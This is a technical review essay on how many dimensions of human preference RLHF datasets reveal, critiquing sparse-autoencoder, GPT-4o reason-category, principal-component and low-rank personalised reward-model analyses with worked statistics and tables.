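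### What the answers allow raters to show

Before counting anything, an analyst should check how the two answers in each pair differ. Movva and colleagues distinguish a dataset's measurable preferences, the features that vary between paired answers, from its expressed preferences, the features that predict the raters' choices.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a preference that a dataset can fail to measure. When a user tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss, some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the chatbot only writes secular replies, comparisons between them contain no information about this difference.

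Their evidence suggests this problem is common. They prepared answers at opposite ends of two value scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression (individual autonomy). About 15,000 people in five countries each chose between answers to 20 everyday prompts. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell at the secular and self-expression ends, where only 41% of the participants scored.

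Some of the spread in participants' scores is due to chance, because each score averages only about seven choices. People who picked at random among traditional, balanced and secular answers would get scores with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The lack of variety in the models' answers doesn't depend on this chance variation.

On average, only 15% of sets of four ordinary answers included a traditional one. If every answer has the same independent chance of being traditional, that chance is about 4%, and about 8% of random pairs have exactly one traditional answer. Only those pairs would provide any evidence about this preference. Making the models' word choice more random didn't reliably help, but asking one model for four answers with diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%.

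Zhang, Milli and colleagues used a diverse-values prompt to collect the 233,319 comparisons in Community Alignment. Four common training methods all struggled to learn the two value scales from PRISM's independently sampled answers but did better with answers from this prompt. An analyst would therefore find few values in PRISM and many in Community Alignment. The prompt also affects the count in Community Alignment, because it determines which values the answers express.

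Style matters in both datasets, so the contrast is only partial. In PRISM, Movva and colleagues find that an informative answer wins 44 percentage points more often than a refusal or a brief acknowledgement. In Community Alignment, writing prose instead of a list lowers the win rate by 48 points, the largest effect in that dataset.

### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

Movva and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on differences between embeddings. This network rebuilds each difference from a few active features. The encoder turns the 1,536 numbers in each difference into 32 feature values and sets all but about four to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining value by a direction in the embedding space and adds up the results. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to bring the sum as close as possible to the original difference.

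If a feature represents lists, its value is positive when answer A uses lists more than answer B, and negative when B uses them more. This step doesn't use the raters' choices, so an analyst can check which preferences are measurable before paying anyone to compare the answers.

GPT-5 then reads five pairs where a feature has a large value and writes a short description of how the two answers differ. A smaller model reads 300 other pairs and marks which answer in each pair fits the description better. The researchers keep the feature if these marks correlate significantly with the feature's values. On average, 19.6 of 32 sparse autoencoder features passed this test, compared with 4.9 of 32 principal components of the same embedding differences. The sparse autoencoder is therefore much better at producing features that people can name, but this test doesn't show whether it finds the right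 number of features.

Only the last step uses the raters' choices. For each feature, a logistic regression predicts the choice from the feature's value and the difference in word count. Controlling for length prevents a feature from looking important just because it occurs in longer answers, but it also keeps length itself out of the list of expressed preferences. In Community Alignment, the feature "prose instead of lists" has an average coefficient of −0.37, so an increase of one standard deviation in that feature multiplies an answer's odds of being chosen by e^−0.37 ≈ 0.69.

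To test how much the features capture, the researchers predict choices from all 32 at once and compare these predictions with those of a reward model trained on the same data. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a model scores a random pair that A won higher than a random pair that B won. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Dataset | Features with a reliable description | Of these, predict choices | AUC, 32 features | AUC, reward model |
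|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 22 | 7 | 0.700 | 0.716 |
| Community Alignment | 31 | 29 | 0.687 | 0.769 |
| HH-RLHF | 24 | 15 | 0.587 | 0.789 |
| PRISM | 23 | 13 | 0.671 | 0.722 |
| Reddit | 25 | 12 | 0.717 | 0.833 |
| Average | 25 | 15.2 | 0.672 | 0.766 |

On average across datasets, the features achieve 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. This share is 93% for LMArena but only 30% for HH-RLHF. One reason may be that the features describe the answers without the prompt, whereas HH-RLHF raters reward compliance on some prompts and refusal on others. Adding interactions between prompt and answer to the embeddings raised the AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674, which closed about a fifth of the gap to the reward model. Most of the gap must come from something else, or from interactions this simple method can't represent.

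The features can't represent correctness well either. Movva and colleagues removed mathematics, coding and other questions with objectively correct answers, because text embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right. So a short list of features from this method is not evidence that raters ignore accuracy.

Some Community Alignment raters explained their choices in writing. For 5,000 comparisons, a language model judged whether any of the active features matched the rater's explanation. At least one matched 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. The features evidently capture some of what raters noticed, though a third of explanations match by chance. The judge also counted a match even if the rater liked what the feature penalised, so the test shows that a feature was relevant to a choice but not that it influenced the choice in the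 direction the regression found.

### Why 32 is a setting

Movva and colleagues set the limit of 32 before training, so the decoder has 32 directions whatever the data contain. Higher limits made a larger share of the features redundant but still increased the number of non-redundant ones. In Community Alignment, a limit of 32 gave 24 non-redundant features and a limit of 128 gave 72. The researchers describe the choice of limit as a judgement call and suggest a higher one for more varied datasets.

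The number of non-redundant features also varies between analyses with the same limit of 32 features. The average per dataset is 18.0 in the comparison with principal components, but 12.6 (39.3% of 32) in the test of different limits. The two analyses may have used different training runs or definitions of redundancy. If so, the count is not a measured property of the raters, because those choices change it by almost a third.

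Counting only the features that predict choices doesn't solve the problem, because statistical significance depends on the number of comparisons as well as the size of the effect. In Community Alignment, the largest of the datasets, 29 of the 31 described features are statistically significant, including at least one of the three with effects of two percentage points or less. In LMArena, only seven features are significant, although ten have effects of five points or more. The difference between 29 and 7 is therefore weak evidence that Community Alignment raters cared about more things.

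Several features can also reflect one preference. In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability lowers an answer's win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues looked at examples and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. In one example, a user asked for outfits for a formal event, and the rejected answer recommended renting or buying second-hand.

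The same explanation could apply to much of the list. Seven features with positive effects are the absence of a theme, such as community (+20 points), technology (+19) or economics (+14). All seven could reflect a single preference for answers that stick to the question, split into separate features because the diverse-values prompt produced a different digression each time. Adding a relevance rating to the regression would test this. If the effects of the separate themes shrank towards zero, one dimension would explain them.

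Features can overlap even if each remains significant when the others are in the regression. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, three features describe answers that fulfil harmful requests or explain how to commit wrongdoing. When the researchers fitted the dataset's ten strongest features together, all ten still predicted choices. With many comparisons, a joint regression can detect small differences between features that most people would group together.

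The list can also be incomplete. Movva and colleagues compared their ten strongest features in each of five datasets with ten principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. That method has a language model propose principles from individual comparisons and then groups them. With both lists in the same regression, 34 of the 50 features and 21 of the 50 principles were significant. The principles therefore contain information about the choices that isn't in the ten features.

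The general themes seem fairly stable. The researchers repeated the analysis of HH-RLHF with a different random start and with a different embedding model, and most of the matched features they show are similar. However, they matched each feature to its nearest counterpart, which always exists even when the two features differ. One match pairs a feature about withholding instructions for harmful acts with one about brief answers that lack detail. The check is evidence that themes such as refusals and clarifying questions recur, but it doesn't test whether the runs contain the same number of distinct features.

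### Refusals in HH-RLHF and LMArena

Refusing lowers an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points on LMArena, while withholding harmful or unethical advice raises it by 14 points in HH-RLHF. Avoiding sexual or intimate roleplay also lowers the win rate on LMArena, by 14 points. This effect didn't change when Movva and colleagues removed all comparisons with an explicit refusal, which made up 8.8% of the LMArena data. Users' dislike of being refused therefore doesn't fully explain their preference for sexual content.

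These votes strongly affect model rankings. After the researchers reversed the 1,000 votes where the refusal feature was strongest, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on the site's rating scale, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

Refusal could still be a single dimension that the two groups of raters weigh differently. Averaging the effects of +14 and −31 gives a penalty of about 8 points, which describes neither group. The comparison is rough because each dataset has its own autoencoder and the refusal features aren't defined identically. LMArena visitors write their own prompts, so people who vote on a refusal have usually had their own request refused. HH-RLHF crowdworkers wrote harmful requests because the task required it. The opposite effects may therefore come partly from the task rather than from different values.

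For 12 other features, the researchers had a language model apply one definition of each feature to 10,000 comparisons from each of five datasets. Raters on Reddit and LMArena often had the opposite preference to raters in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. Flippant jokes, for example, raised the win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. This is better evidence that a feature's effect changes sign between datasets, because the definition stayed the same.

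### From 4,469 phrases to 21 categories

Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, count reasons instead of text features. They started with 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena and kept the 18,319 that were in English, had a single prompt and did not end in a tie. They showed GPT-4o each prompt with both answers, told it which had won, and asked for the most likely reasons. This produced 4,469 different phrases, which GPT-4o then grouped in batches until 230 categories remained. The researchers kept the 21 categories that occurred in at least 1% of comparisons.

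The 1% cut-off largely determines the result. The published frequencies show how many categories other cut-offs would leave:

| Minimum share of comparisons | Categories |
|---|---|
| No minimum | 230 |
| 1% | 21 |
| 2% | 13 |
| 5% | 7 |
| 10% | 6 |

The most common categories are clarity (48% of comparisons), thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%) and conciseness (15%). A comparison can have several categories, and the average is about 1.9. Clarity, thoroughness and accuracy together make up 60% of all category labels, while each of the eight rarest categories occurs in less than 2% of comparisons.

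The categories aren't independent dimensions, and the procedure doesn't test for independence. GPT-4o was instructed to phrase each reason as wanting more of something, so a single scale can become two categories. A rater who chose a longer answer would count towards thoroughness, and one who chose a shorter answer towards conciseness, even if both were responding to length. The prompt also specified "stylistic" reasons, which may have made reasons such as accuracy or safety less common.

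Movva and colleagues describe 22 features in LMArena data and Vodrahalli and colleagues describe 21 categories, but the similar totals are a coincidence. Refusal has the largest effect of the 22 features, yet none of the 21 categories is about refusals or unsafe content, though categories such as "helpfulness" could include some of these cases. The two studies also used different releases of the data and different filters, so neither list can confirm the other.

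### What the 89% measures

*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* uses one figure, more than 89%, for three different quantities. In the abstract, it is the share of "preference variation across individuals" that the 21 categories capture. In the method section, it is the share of the 4,469 distinct phrases that the categories represent. In a caption, it is the share of the original dataset.

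A share of distinct phrases gives a phrase that GPT-4o used once the same weight as one it used thousands of times, so it doesn't measure a share of variance. Relevance and conciseness each occur in about 15% of comparisons, but relevance has 202 phrases and conciseness has 28. Relevance therefore counts about seven times as much by this measure, only because GPT-4o described it in more ways.

The 89% figure also does not measure differences between people, because no step in the procedure groups the choices by person. If all visitors had the same tastes and valued both clarity and accuracy, GPT-4o would give clarity as the reason when the answers differed in clarity, and accuracy when they differed in accuracy. The procedure could still produce the same 21 categories and the same 89%. Measuring differences between people requires several choices from each person and a table with one row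 per person.

The 89% figure also doesn't match the published phrase counts. The counts for the 21 categories add up to 2,752, which is 62% of 4,469. Perhaps 89% is the share of comparisons with at least one of the categories, or a share that counts repeated phrases each time they occur. Either would reasonably measure how widely the categories apply, but not variance.

Vodrahalli and colleagues also tested the categories with 50 raters, who each judged 20 comparisons. Raters saw both answers, learned which one people had preferred, and ticked every reason they thought applied. The options were GPT-4o's phrase for that comparison, four phrases sampled from other comparisons, and "other reason(s)". Some of the sampled phrases came from the same category or topic as the phrase written for that comparison.

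Raters chose GPT-4o's phrase more than 70% of the time, well above the rate for a random phrase. They also chose phrases from the same category more often than random ones. This is good evidence that the reasons are plausible and that the categories group similar reasons.

Raters ticked "other reason(s)" 8.35% of the time, and the researchers conclude from this that the 21 categories cover over 90% of real human preferences. But the raters saw five phrases rather than the 21 categories, and GPT-4o had written one of the phrases to explain that particular choice. A rater who found that phrase plausible had little reason to tick "other", even if something else had decided the original vote. The raters were also guessing at other people's reasons, and the survey told them that most people preferred the winning answer, although each comparison in the dataset records only one visitor's vote.

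GPT-4o had the same advantage because it was told the winner before it suggested reasons. Pitis and colleagues' experiment with stated contexts showed how much this can inflate apparent accuracy. A stronger test would fit weights for the 21 categories on some comparisons and predict the winner in others, using category ratings from a model that was not told the winner.

Vodrahalli and colleagues did test whether a model could learn individual categories. They trained two language models on the comparisons in each category and had an AI judge score the results. Training on conciseness shortened one model's answers by about 60%, so a model can clearly learn this category. They report improvements for nearly 40% of categories, but their results show significant improvements in only 14 of the 42 combinations of category and model (33%), and significant declines in three. Neither model improved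 on clarity, thoroughness or accuracy, the three most common categories, and one got worse on clarity. They suggest that their training method suits style better than facts. This could explain the result for accuracy, but it is less convincing for clarity.

### Models restricted to named dimensions

Some researchers limit the model to a few dimensions from the start, because estimating many weights takes a lot of data. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) reports that with n comparisons and d attributes that may all matter, the best achievable error is proportional to d/n. A model with 1,536 attributes would therefore need 48 times as many comparisons as one with 32 to reach the same error. The paper's more efficient method assumes that only a few attributes drive choices in a given context. *SparseRM* (2025) selects a chosen number of directions, K, from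 a sparse autoencoder inside a language model. A small network then turns an answer's positions along those directions into a single score.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes each judgement as a weighted combination of K qualities that people can name, such as factual accuracy and politeness. The weights are never negative and can change with the prompt and the pair of answers. Ideally, they are close to 1 for the qualities that matter in that comparison and close to 0 for the rest.

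This is a plausible description of how people judge, but without limits on the weights, it can explain almost any data. If the winner is better on at least one quality, giving that quality all the weight explains the choice. With ten unrelated qualities, a winner chosen by coin toss would be better on at least one of them 99.9% of the time. An analyst can test such a model only by predicting the weights before seeing the choice.

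*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) uses fixed directions and estimates one set of weights per person. It finds the directions without using human choices. The researchers sample 100 pairs of options, such as films or AI answers, and have a language model generate five reasons for choosing each option. The model condenses the reasons into about 50 themes and then into K dimensions, each with a name and a description of its low and high ends. It also labels which of two options scores higher on each dimension. The researchers turn those labels into scores with the Bradley–Terry model and find the direction in the embedding space that best predicts the scores.

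The researchers chose K = 10 for moral dilemmas and films and K = 15 for wines and AI answers, based on where a plot of the variance covered starts to flatten. The 15 dimensions for AI answers include conciseness, structure, clarity, depth and formality. Some appear to overlap, such as actionability and practicality. Even after the researchers set the directions at right angles, they could predict an average of 46% of the variance along each one from the other 14, compared with 12% for moral dilemmas.

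The 15 dimensions also cover only 6% of the variance in differences between the embeddings of AI answers, or 14% of what the best 15 directions could cover. Much of that variance probably reflects differences in topic between prompts, because the researchers calculated it from answers drawn independently from the whole collection. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so the dimensions could still describe their preferences well.

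Wojtowicz and colleagues ran experiments on moral dilemmas with 450 people and on films with 449, and each person made 20 choices. In the groups that gave no extra feedback, a model restricted to the ten named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than one restricted to ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. It also did better than ten principal components on dilemmas and about equally well on films. The named dimensions are therefore useful when there are only 20 choices per person. The experiments did not test the dimensions for AI answers against human choices.

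The gains don't show that people have ten dimensions of preference. The researchers also simulated participants who each cared about only two or three of the ten, and the gains over random directions were similar, at 6.5 points for dilemmas and 9.6 for films. The experiments with people didn't compare different values of K, so five or 20 named dimensions might have predicted their choices just as well.

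In other groups, participants could confirm or remove statements such as "You love action intensity" after each choice. This improved predictions by 4.5 points for dilemmas but made no clear difference for films (−0.7 points, within chance). The film participants still clearly preferred the summaries of their tastes that used this feedback. People can therefore agree with a description of their preferences even when it predicts their choices no better, so their agreement is weak evidence that they use the named dimensions.

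## Applying principal components to embeddings of preferred and rejected answers

Analysts can also look for directions in the embeddings without naming features beforehand. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Decomposed Reward Models. The method subtracts the rejected answer's embedding from the preferred one's, extracts principal components from the differences, and treats each component as a separate reward score. These scores help to adapt a reward model to a new criterion from a handful of examples. The number of components doesn't show how many preferences the raters have, because the components depend almost entirely on how the answers differ, and which answer the raters chose hardly affects them.

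### From embedding differences to a personal score

A reward model turns a prompt and its answer into an embedding, multiplies each number in it by a learned weight, and adds up the results. The weights define a direction in the embedding space, and answers further along it score higher. Luo and colleagues keep the embeddings fixed and replace the learned direction with principal components. They compute them from 550,000 comparisons, which include human choices from HH-RLHF and AI-generated labels from UltraFeedback.

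The analysis yields as many components as the embedding has numbers, so the same comparisons give 2,048 components with the smaller reward model, Gemma-2B, and 4,096 with the larger one, Llama3-8B. To adapt to a new user, the method keeps the 50 components with the most variance. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so the method uses each one and its reverse, for a total of 100 scores.

They then use a few of the user's choices to weight each score in proportion to exp(−L), where L is the score's average Bradley–Terry loss on those choices. The value exp(−L) is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the score assigns to the answers the user chose. Suppose a component's scores for the two answers differ by 1 in each of five comparisons. If it scores the chosen answer higher every time, it gets 0.73 and its reverse gets 0.27, for a net weight of 0.46. If it scores the chosen answer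 higher three times out of five, the weights are 0.49 and 0.40, for a net weight of only 0.09. Components unrelated to the user's choices are therefore mostly cancelled out by their reverses.

For small separations, a component's net weight is proportional to its average separation over the examples. The weighted sum of the components is roughly the average difference between the chosen and rejected embeddings in the five examples, restricted to the space the 50 components span. The method also rescales the features, which changes the proportions. A new answer scores well if it lies in the direction in which the user's chosen answers differed from the rejected ones. Any set of directions that covers the relevant part of the embedding could do this, even if a person could not interpret any single direction.

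### The link to the Bradley–Terry model

Luo and colleagues justify using principal components with a short derivation. Let z be the embedding difference for one comparison, w a direction, and w·z the resulting difference in scores. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model with a penalty λ on large weights means maximising

average of log σ(w·z) − λ|w|², where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)).

They assume that the differences average zero and approximate 1 − σ(u) by ½ + cu for small u, without giving a value for the constant c. They conclude that the best direction w satisfies Σw = (2λ/c)w, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the differences. That would make w a principal component with variance 2λ/c.

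The following check is not in the paper. The slope of 1 − σ(u) at zero is −¼, so c = −¼ and the condition becomes Σw = −8λw. A covariance matrix can't have a negative eigenvalue, so the only solution is w = 0, which predicts 50% for every comparison. Removing the approximation doesn't change this result. If the differences average zero, the score differences also average zero in every direction. Because log σ is concave, its average then can't exceed log ½, the value at w = 0.

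The paper also states the problem with w fixed at length 1, which rules out zero. For small scores,

log σ(u) ≈ −ln 2 + u/2 − u²/8.

When the data are centred, the middle term averages zero and the remaining terms average −ln 2 minus one-eighth of the variance along w. The last principal component therefore fits best, because it has the least variance, and the first fits worst.

If the analyst doesn't centre the data, the middle term averages to half the mean difference along w, and for small scores it outweighs the squared term. The best direction then points towards the mean difference between preferred and rejected answers. With a penalty, the same approximation gives each component a weight proportional to m/(v + 8λ), where m is the mean difference along the component and v is its variance. For a given mean difference, a Bradley–Terry model therefore gives less weight to components with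 more variance, whereas principal component analysis ranks them higher.

An example with three features shows how much the results can differ. Suppose the feature differences are independent and normally distributed, and raters care only about correctness.

| Feature | Variance of the difference | Mean difference, preferred minus rejected | How often the feature alone picks the preferred answer |
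|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 9 | 0 | 50% |
| Correctness | 1 | 1 | 84% |
| Exclamation marks | 0.1 | 0 | 50% |

The first principal component is length. The centred, fixed-length version of Bradley–Terry selects exclamation marks, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model puts all its weight on correctness. In a biology preprint, Lengerich simulates the same problem with two groups of points. One group lies above the other, but the points vary most from side to side, so the first component fails to separate the groups.

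The experiments evidently used centred data. Luo and colleagues say in an appendix that they ran the analysis with the default settings of scikit-learn, a software library. Its *PCA* function centres the input but doesn't scale it, according to its documentation. The analysis therefore removed the mean difference, the quantity that matters most to a Bradley–Terry model, before extracting any components.

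Luo and colleagues say the relationship is approximate and doesn't imply that the two methods are equivalent. Their experiments don't depend on the derivation. But the derivation gives no reason to expect the components with the most variance to be the ones raters care about.

### How little the choices affect the components

Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a comparison flips the sign of every number in their embedding difference. Without centring, principal component analysis uses only the products of pairs of numbers within each difference, and the swap leaves those products unchanged. The uncentred components would therefore be identical if coin tosses had decided every comparison.

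Centring makes the result depend on the choices, but only through the mean difference. It subtracts a rank-one matrix, the mean difference multiplied by its own transpose. By a standard result about eigenvalues, this can change the number of eigenvalues above any fixed cut-off by at most one. Replacing all 550,000 choices with coin tosses would therefore also change the count by at most one.

Centring also makes preferences harder to find. In the example above, it reduces the average squared difference in correctness from 2 to 1, because it removes the half that comes from raters' preference for correct answers. The average squared differences in length and exclamation marks stay the same, because raters ignore both.

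The eigenvalues therefore describe variation in answers, as in the table of feature differences for the wasps' nest. The 550,000 comparisons come from several sources with different kinds of prompts and answers, so some components may only separate the sources. To learn about preferences, an analyst also has to check which components predict the choices.

Of the top 100 principal components, the first has the highest overall accuracy for both reward models. On RewardBench, a benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning comparisons, it reaches 73.5% with Gemma-2B and 86.9% with Llama3-8B, compared with 73.3% and 86.2% for a single score trained on the same data used to find the components. Luo and colleagues take this as support for the idea that principal component analysis can approximate preference learning.

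A simpler explanation is that the first component largely recovers a score the models had already learned to produce. Both sets of embeddings come from models already trained to score answers, and the last layer of such a model plausibly varies most along the direction its score uses. Embeddings from a language model without reward training would be a better test. The paper includes one such model but reports only its results after adaptation, not the accuracy of its individual components.

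### Random directions as a control

The main test of adaptation uses the preference reversal data of Pitis and colleagues, in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote the answers and the criteria. Luo and colleagues selected five attributes: user-friendliness, narrative quality, linguistic creativity, scientific rigour and humour. Each attribute stands in for a new user, so the test doesn't involve any actual person's tastes. For each attribute, the method is given five comparisons and then predicts the preferred answers.

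They compare their method with a single trained score, several trained scores that share a base, and 100 random directions. They weight the random directions using five examples, as in their own method.

| Method | Gemma-2B reward model | Llama3-8B reward model | Gemma-2-9B language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trained score | 71.4% | 84.4% | 74.6% |
| Several trained scores | 72.1% | 83.2% | not reported |
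| Random directions, uniform | 84.8% | 82.3% | 63.0% |
| Random directions, Gaussian | 77.1% | 87.5% | not reported |
| Principal components | 90.0% | 93.1% | 79.6% |

Principal components do best with every model. They beat a single trained score by 18.6 percentage points on Gemma-2B and 8.7 on Llama3-8B. But the trained score doesn't use the five examples of what the new user wants, so these gains combine the benefit of the components with the benefit of having those examples.

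Random directions help to show how much of the improvement depends on the principal components. They use the same embeddings, examples and number of scores, but contain no information about preferences or variance. The better of the two random sets gains 13.4 points over the trained score on Gemma-2B, or 72% of the full improvement, and 3.1 points on Llama3-8B, or 36%. That part of the improvement comes from fitting a flexible score to five relevant examples, so it can't be evidence that the components are dimensions of preference.

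The principal components still beat the better random set by 5.2 points on Gemma-2B and 5.6 on Llama3-8B, but luck in drawing the random directions could explain much of this gap. The two random sets differ from each other by 7.7 and 5.2 points, and the better one on Gemma-2B is the worse one on Llama3-8B. In a space with thousands of dimensions, uniform and Gaussian random numbers should give almost the same spread of directions, provided both are centred on zero. The paper's standard deviations, about two points for most of these averages, measure variation across 20 samples of examples, not across repeated draws of directions. Repeatedly drawing sets of 100 random directions would show how often a random set does as well as the principal components.

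The random sets may also have been at a disadvantage. The paper mentions including the reverse of each direction only for the principal components. Including it makes the scores from uninformative directions cancel. If the random sets lacked these reversed directions, each uninformative direction kept about half the weight of a perfect one and added noise.

The result for the language model is better evidence that the choice of directions matters. Principal components beat random directions by 16.6 points on this test, but beat the trained score by only 5.0. The relative gains over the trained score are 6.7% on this test and 9.4% on RewardBench. The paper's text reports them as 26% and 7.8%, which are the relative gains over random directions.

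On RewardBench, with 15 examples for each category, the differences between methods are smaller.

| Method | Gemma-2B, overall | Gemma-2B, Chat Hard | Llama3-8B, overall | Llama3-8B, Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained score | 73.3% | 46.7% | 87.1% | 68.4% |
| Better set of random directions | 78.7% | 57.3% | 86.8% | 66.3% |
| Principal components | 81.4% | 65.0% | 88.5% | 75.5% |

On Llama3-8B, all of the overall gain comes from Chat Hard, the category of difficult chat questions. The principal components do slightly worse than the trained score in each of the other three categories. Adapting this model would therefore help a developer for some purposes and hurt slightly for others.

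Another control would test whether the individual components matter by comparing them with random directions drawn from the space that the top 50 components span. If the random directions did as well, the space would contain useful information but its axes would be arbitrary, and nobody could read each component as a separate preference. Luo and colleagues don't report this comparison. The weighting gives some reason to expect the two to perform similarly, because in the small-score approximation any complete set of perpendicular axes for the same space produces the same weighted sum.

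### The best of 100 components

Luo and colleagues also look for components that match particular attributes. They test the top 100 components on each attribute and report the most accurate. With Gemma-2B, for example, component 9 (counting from zero) is best or joint best for both user-friendliness and humour, and component 12 is best for both narrative and linguistic creativity.

Picking the best of 100 scores produces an accuracy well above 50% even if none of them is related to the attribute. The published accuracies imply between 80 and 104 comparisons per attribute, and 84 for humour. A score unrelated to humour gets 42 of 84 right on average, with a standard deviation of 4.6. The best of 100 independent scores of this kind gets about 53.5 right, or 64%. If the analyst may also reverse each score, the expected best is 65%. Without reversals, the chance that the best of the 100 reaches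 71% is below 1%.

The reported maxima range from 80% to 98% across the two reward models. Picking the highest of several uninformative scores can't explain values this high, so at least some components predict these attributes.

A component could also do well by measuring general quality, so good results don't show that the components are specialised. The last column of the table below gives the best result expected from 100 independent scores, each exactly as accurate as the single trained score.

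| Attribute, Gemma-2B | Comparisons | One trained score | Best of 100 components | Best expected from 100 scores as accurate as the trained one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-friendliness | 89 | 50.6% | 79.8% | 64% |
| Narrative | 80 | 66.2% | 82.5% | 79% |
| Linguistic creativity | 104 | 81.7% | 88.5% | 91% |
| Scientific rigour | 84 | 88.1% | 88.1% | 96% |
| Humour | 84 | 69.0% | 96.4% | 81% |

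The components for user-friendliness and humour score far above this benchmark, so they contain information that the trained score lacks. The other three attributes score close to the benchmark or below it. The benchmark is strict, because most components are probably less accurate than the trained score and their errors overlap. Even so, a gain like the one on narrative, from 66.2% to 82.5%, is only weak evidence that Gemma-2B has a storytelling component.

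Selecting the component with the highest accuracy is also an unreliable way to find the best one. With 89 comparisons, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about four percentage points, and components 9 and 26 tie for user-friendliness. An analyst can avoid most of the problem by using half of the comparisons to choose the component and the other half to measure its accuracy. Selection affects the adaptation results less, because the method sets its weights from five examples instead of searching the whole test set for the best component.

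A component that passes such a test may still fail on different data. A forum post, *Do reward models encode what their labels claim*, examines a reward model with 19 named scores. On RewardBench and HelpSteer2, 17 or 18 of the 19 predict the preferred answer better than chance, but on HH-RLHF only one does. If the post used the usual 5% threshold, about one of 19 useless scores would pass by luck, so even that one could be chance. The number of dimensions that seem to work therefore depends on the comparisons used to test them.

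### How many components the method needs

Luo and colleagues varied the number of scores from 10 to 140. Accuracy rose with more scores but levelled off at about 100, and they suggest that the most meaningful directions lie within that range. Each component also appears in reverse, so 100 scores correspond to 50 components.

The best number of scores depends on how many choices the new user has provided and how the embedding spreads information over its components, so 50 scores don't imply 50 dimensions of preference. With only three examples, fewer scores sometimes worked better, because the method can't weight many of them correctly from so little data. One preference can also require many components. On RewardBench, the chat category depends mainly on the first few components, reasoning depends more on the first 50, and the weight for safety is spread more evenly over all of them.

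The weights also show how much the attributes overlap. For Gemma-2B, the weights for narrative correlate at about 0.87 with those for humour and for linguistic creativity, so the three attributes correspond to much the same direction in the embedding. The weights for scientific rigour correlate at −0.35 with those for narrative. Luo and colleagues suggest that some attributes may be redundant and that rigour may conflict with other preferences. But the data aren't enough to rule out that the correlations come from how GPT-4 Turbo wrote the answers. If it tends to make funny answers more story-like and rigorous answers drier, the weights will show the same correlations whatever people prefer.

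## Testing whether raters differ along stable dimensions

To find dimensions on which people disagree, an analyst needs several choices from each person and a model that gives each person their own weights. A dimension is stable if weights estimated from some of a person's choices help predict the rest. Two studies from 2025 reported large gains from such models, but a later study with stricter controls found none in two datasets of real people.

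### A few weights per person

The usual model assumes that everyone draws on the same few reward directions. Let e(x, y) be the embedding of answer y to prompt x, and let V be a matrix whose K columns are directions in the embedding space. Person u's reward for the answer is

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · (V w_u),

where w_u is a list of K weights. People share the directions and differ only in the weights. Choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with these rewards as the scores. A table of these rewards, with a row for each person and a column for each answer, has rank K at most, so the model is called low-rank.

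Sharing the directions reduces the data needed from each person. With an embedding of 4,096 numbers, a separate reward direction for each person has 4,096 weights. With K = 8, the shared directions contain 32,768 numbers, but everyone's choices help to estimate them. A new person then needs only eight weights, which an ordinary logistic regression can estimate from far fewer comparisons than it would need for 4,096. This only helps if the shared directions cover the new person's tastes.

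However, the choices don't determine the individual directions. Suppose the two directions are detail and warmth, and someone gives them weights of 3 and 1. An analyst could replace them with "detail plus warmth" and "detail minus warmth" and use weights of 2 and 1. The reward is still 3 × detail + warmth, so every prediction stays the same. The same is true of any reversible remixing of the K directions, as long as the weights are adjusted to match. The choices therefore identify only the space the directions span and each person's resulting reward. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* that remixing can give a column of V any similarity to a named concept without changing a prediction, so an analyst who names the columns is naming an arbitrary choice of axes.

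### LoRe's reported gains

In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) fitted this model to fixed embeddings from a pretrained reward model. They required each person's weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, and chose K by cross-validation from values between 2 and 50. They fitted the directions to data from half of the raters and treated the other half as new users.

| Data | Raters | Comparisons per new rater | One shared model | LoRe |
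|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse tastes | 2,000 simulated | 9 | 86.4% | 93.8% |
| PersonalLLM, similar tastes | 2,000 simulated | 9 | 93.2% | 96.0% |
| Reddit summaries, 100 training comparisons per rater | 40 people | 50 | 60.0% | 65.6% |
| Reddit summaries, 150 training comparisons per rater | 40 people | 50 | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| PRISM | 1,286 people | about 4 | 62.5% | 71.0% |

Each simulated rater in PersonalLLM is a weighted mixture of ten reward models, so the table of rewards has rank at most ten. The gains on PersonalLLM confirm that the method works when its low-rank assumption is true. On the Reddit data, the gain falls from 5.6 to 2.8 percentage points when the first group of raters provides 150 comparisons each instead of 100. Part of the 5.6-point gain may therefore be due to how little data the shared model had.

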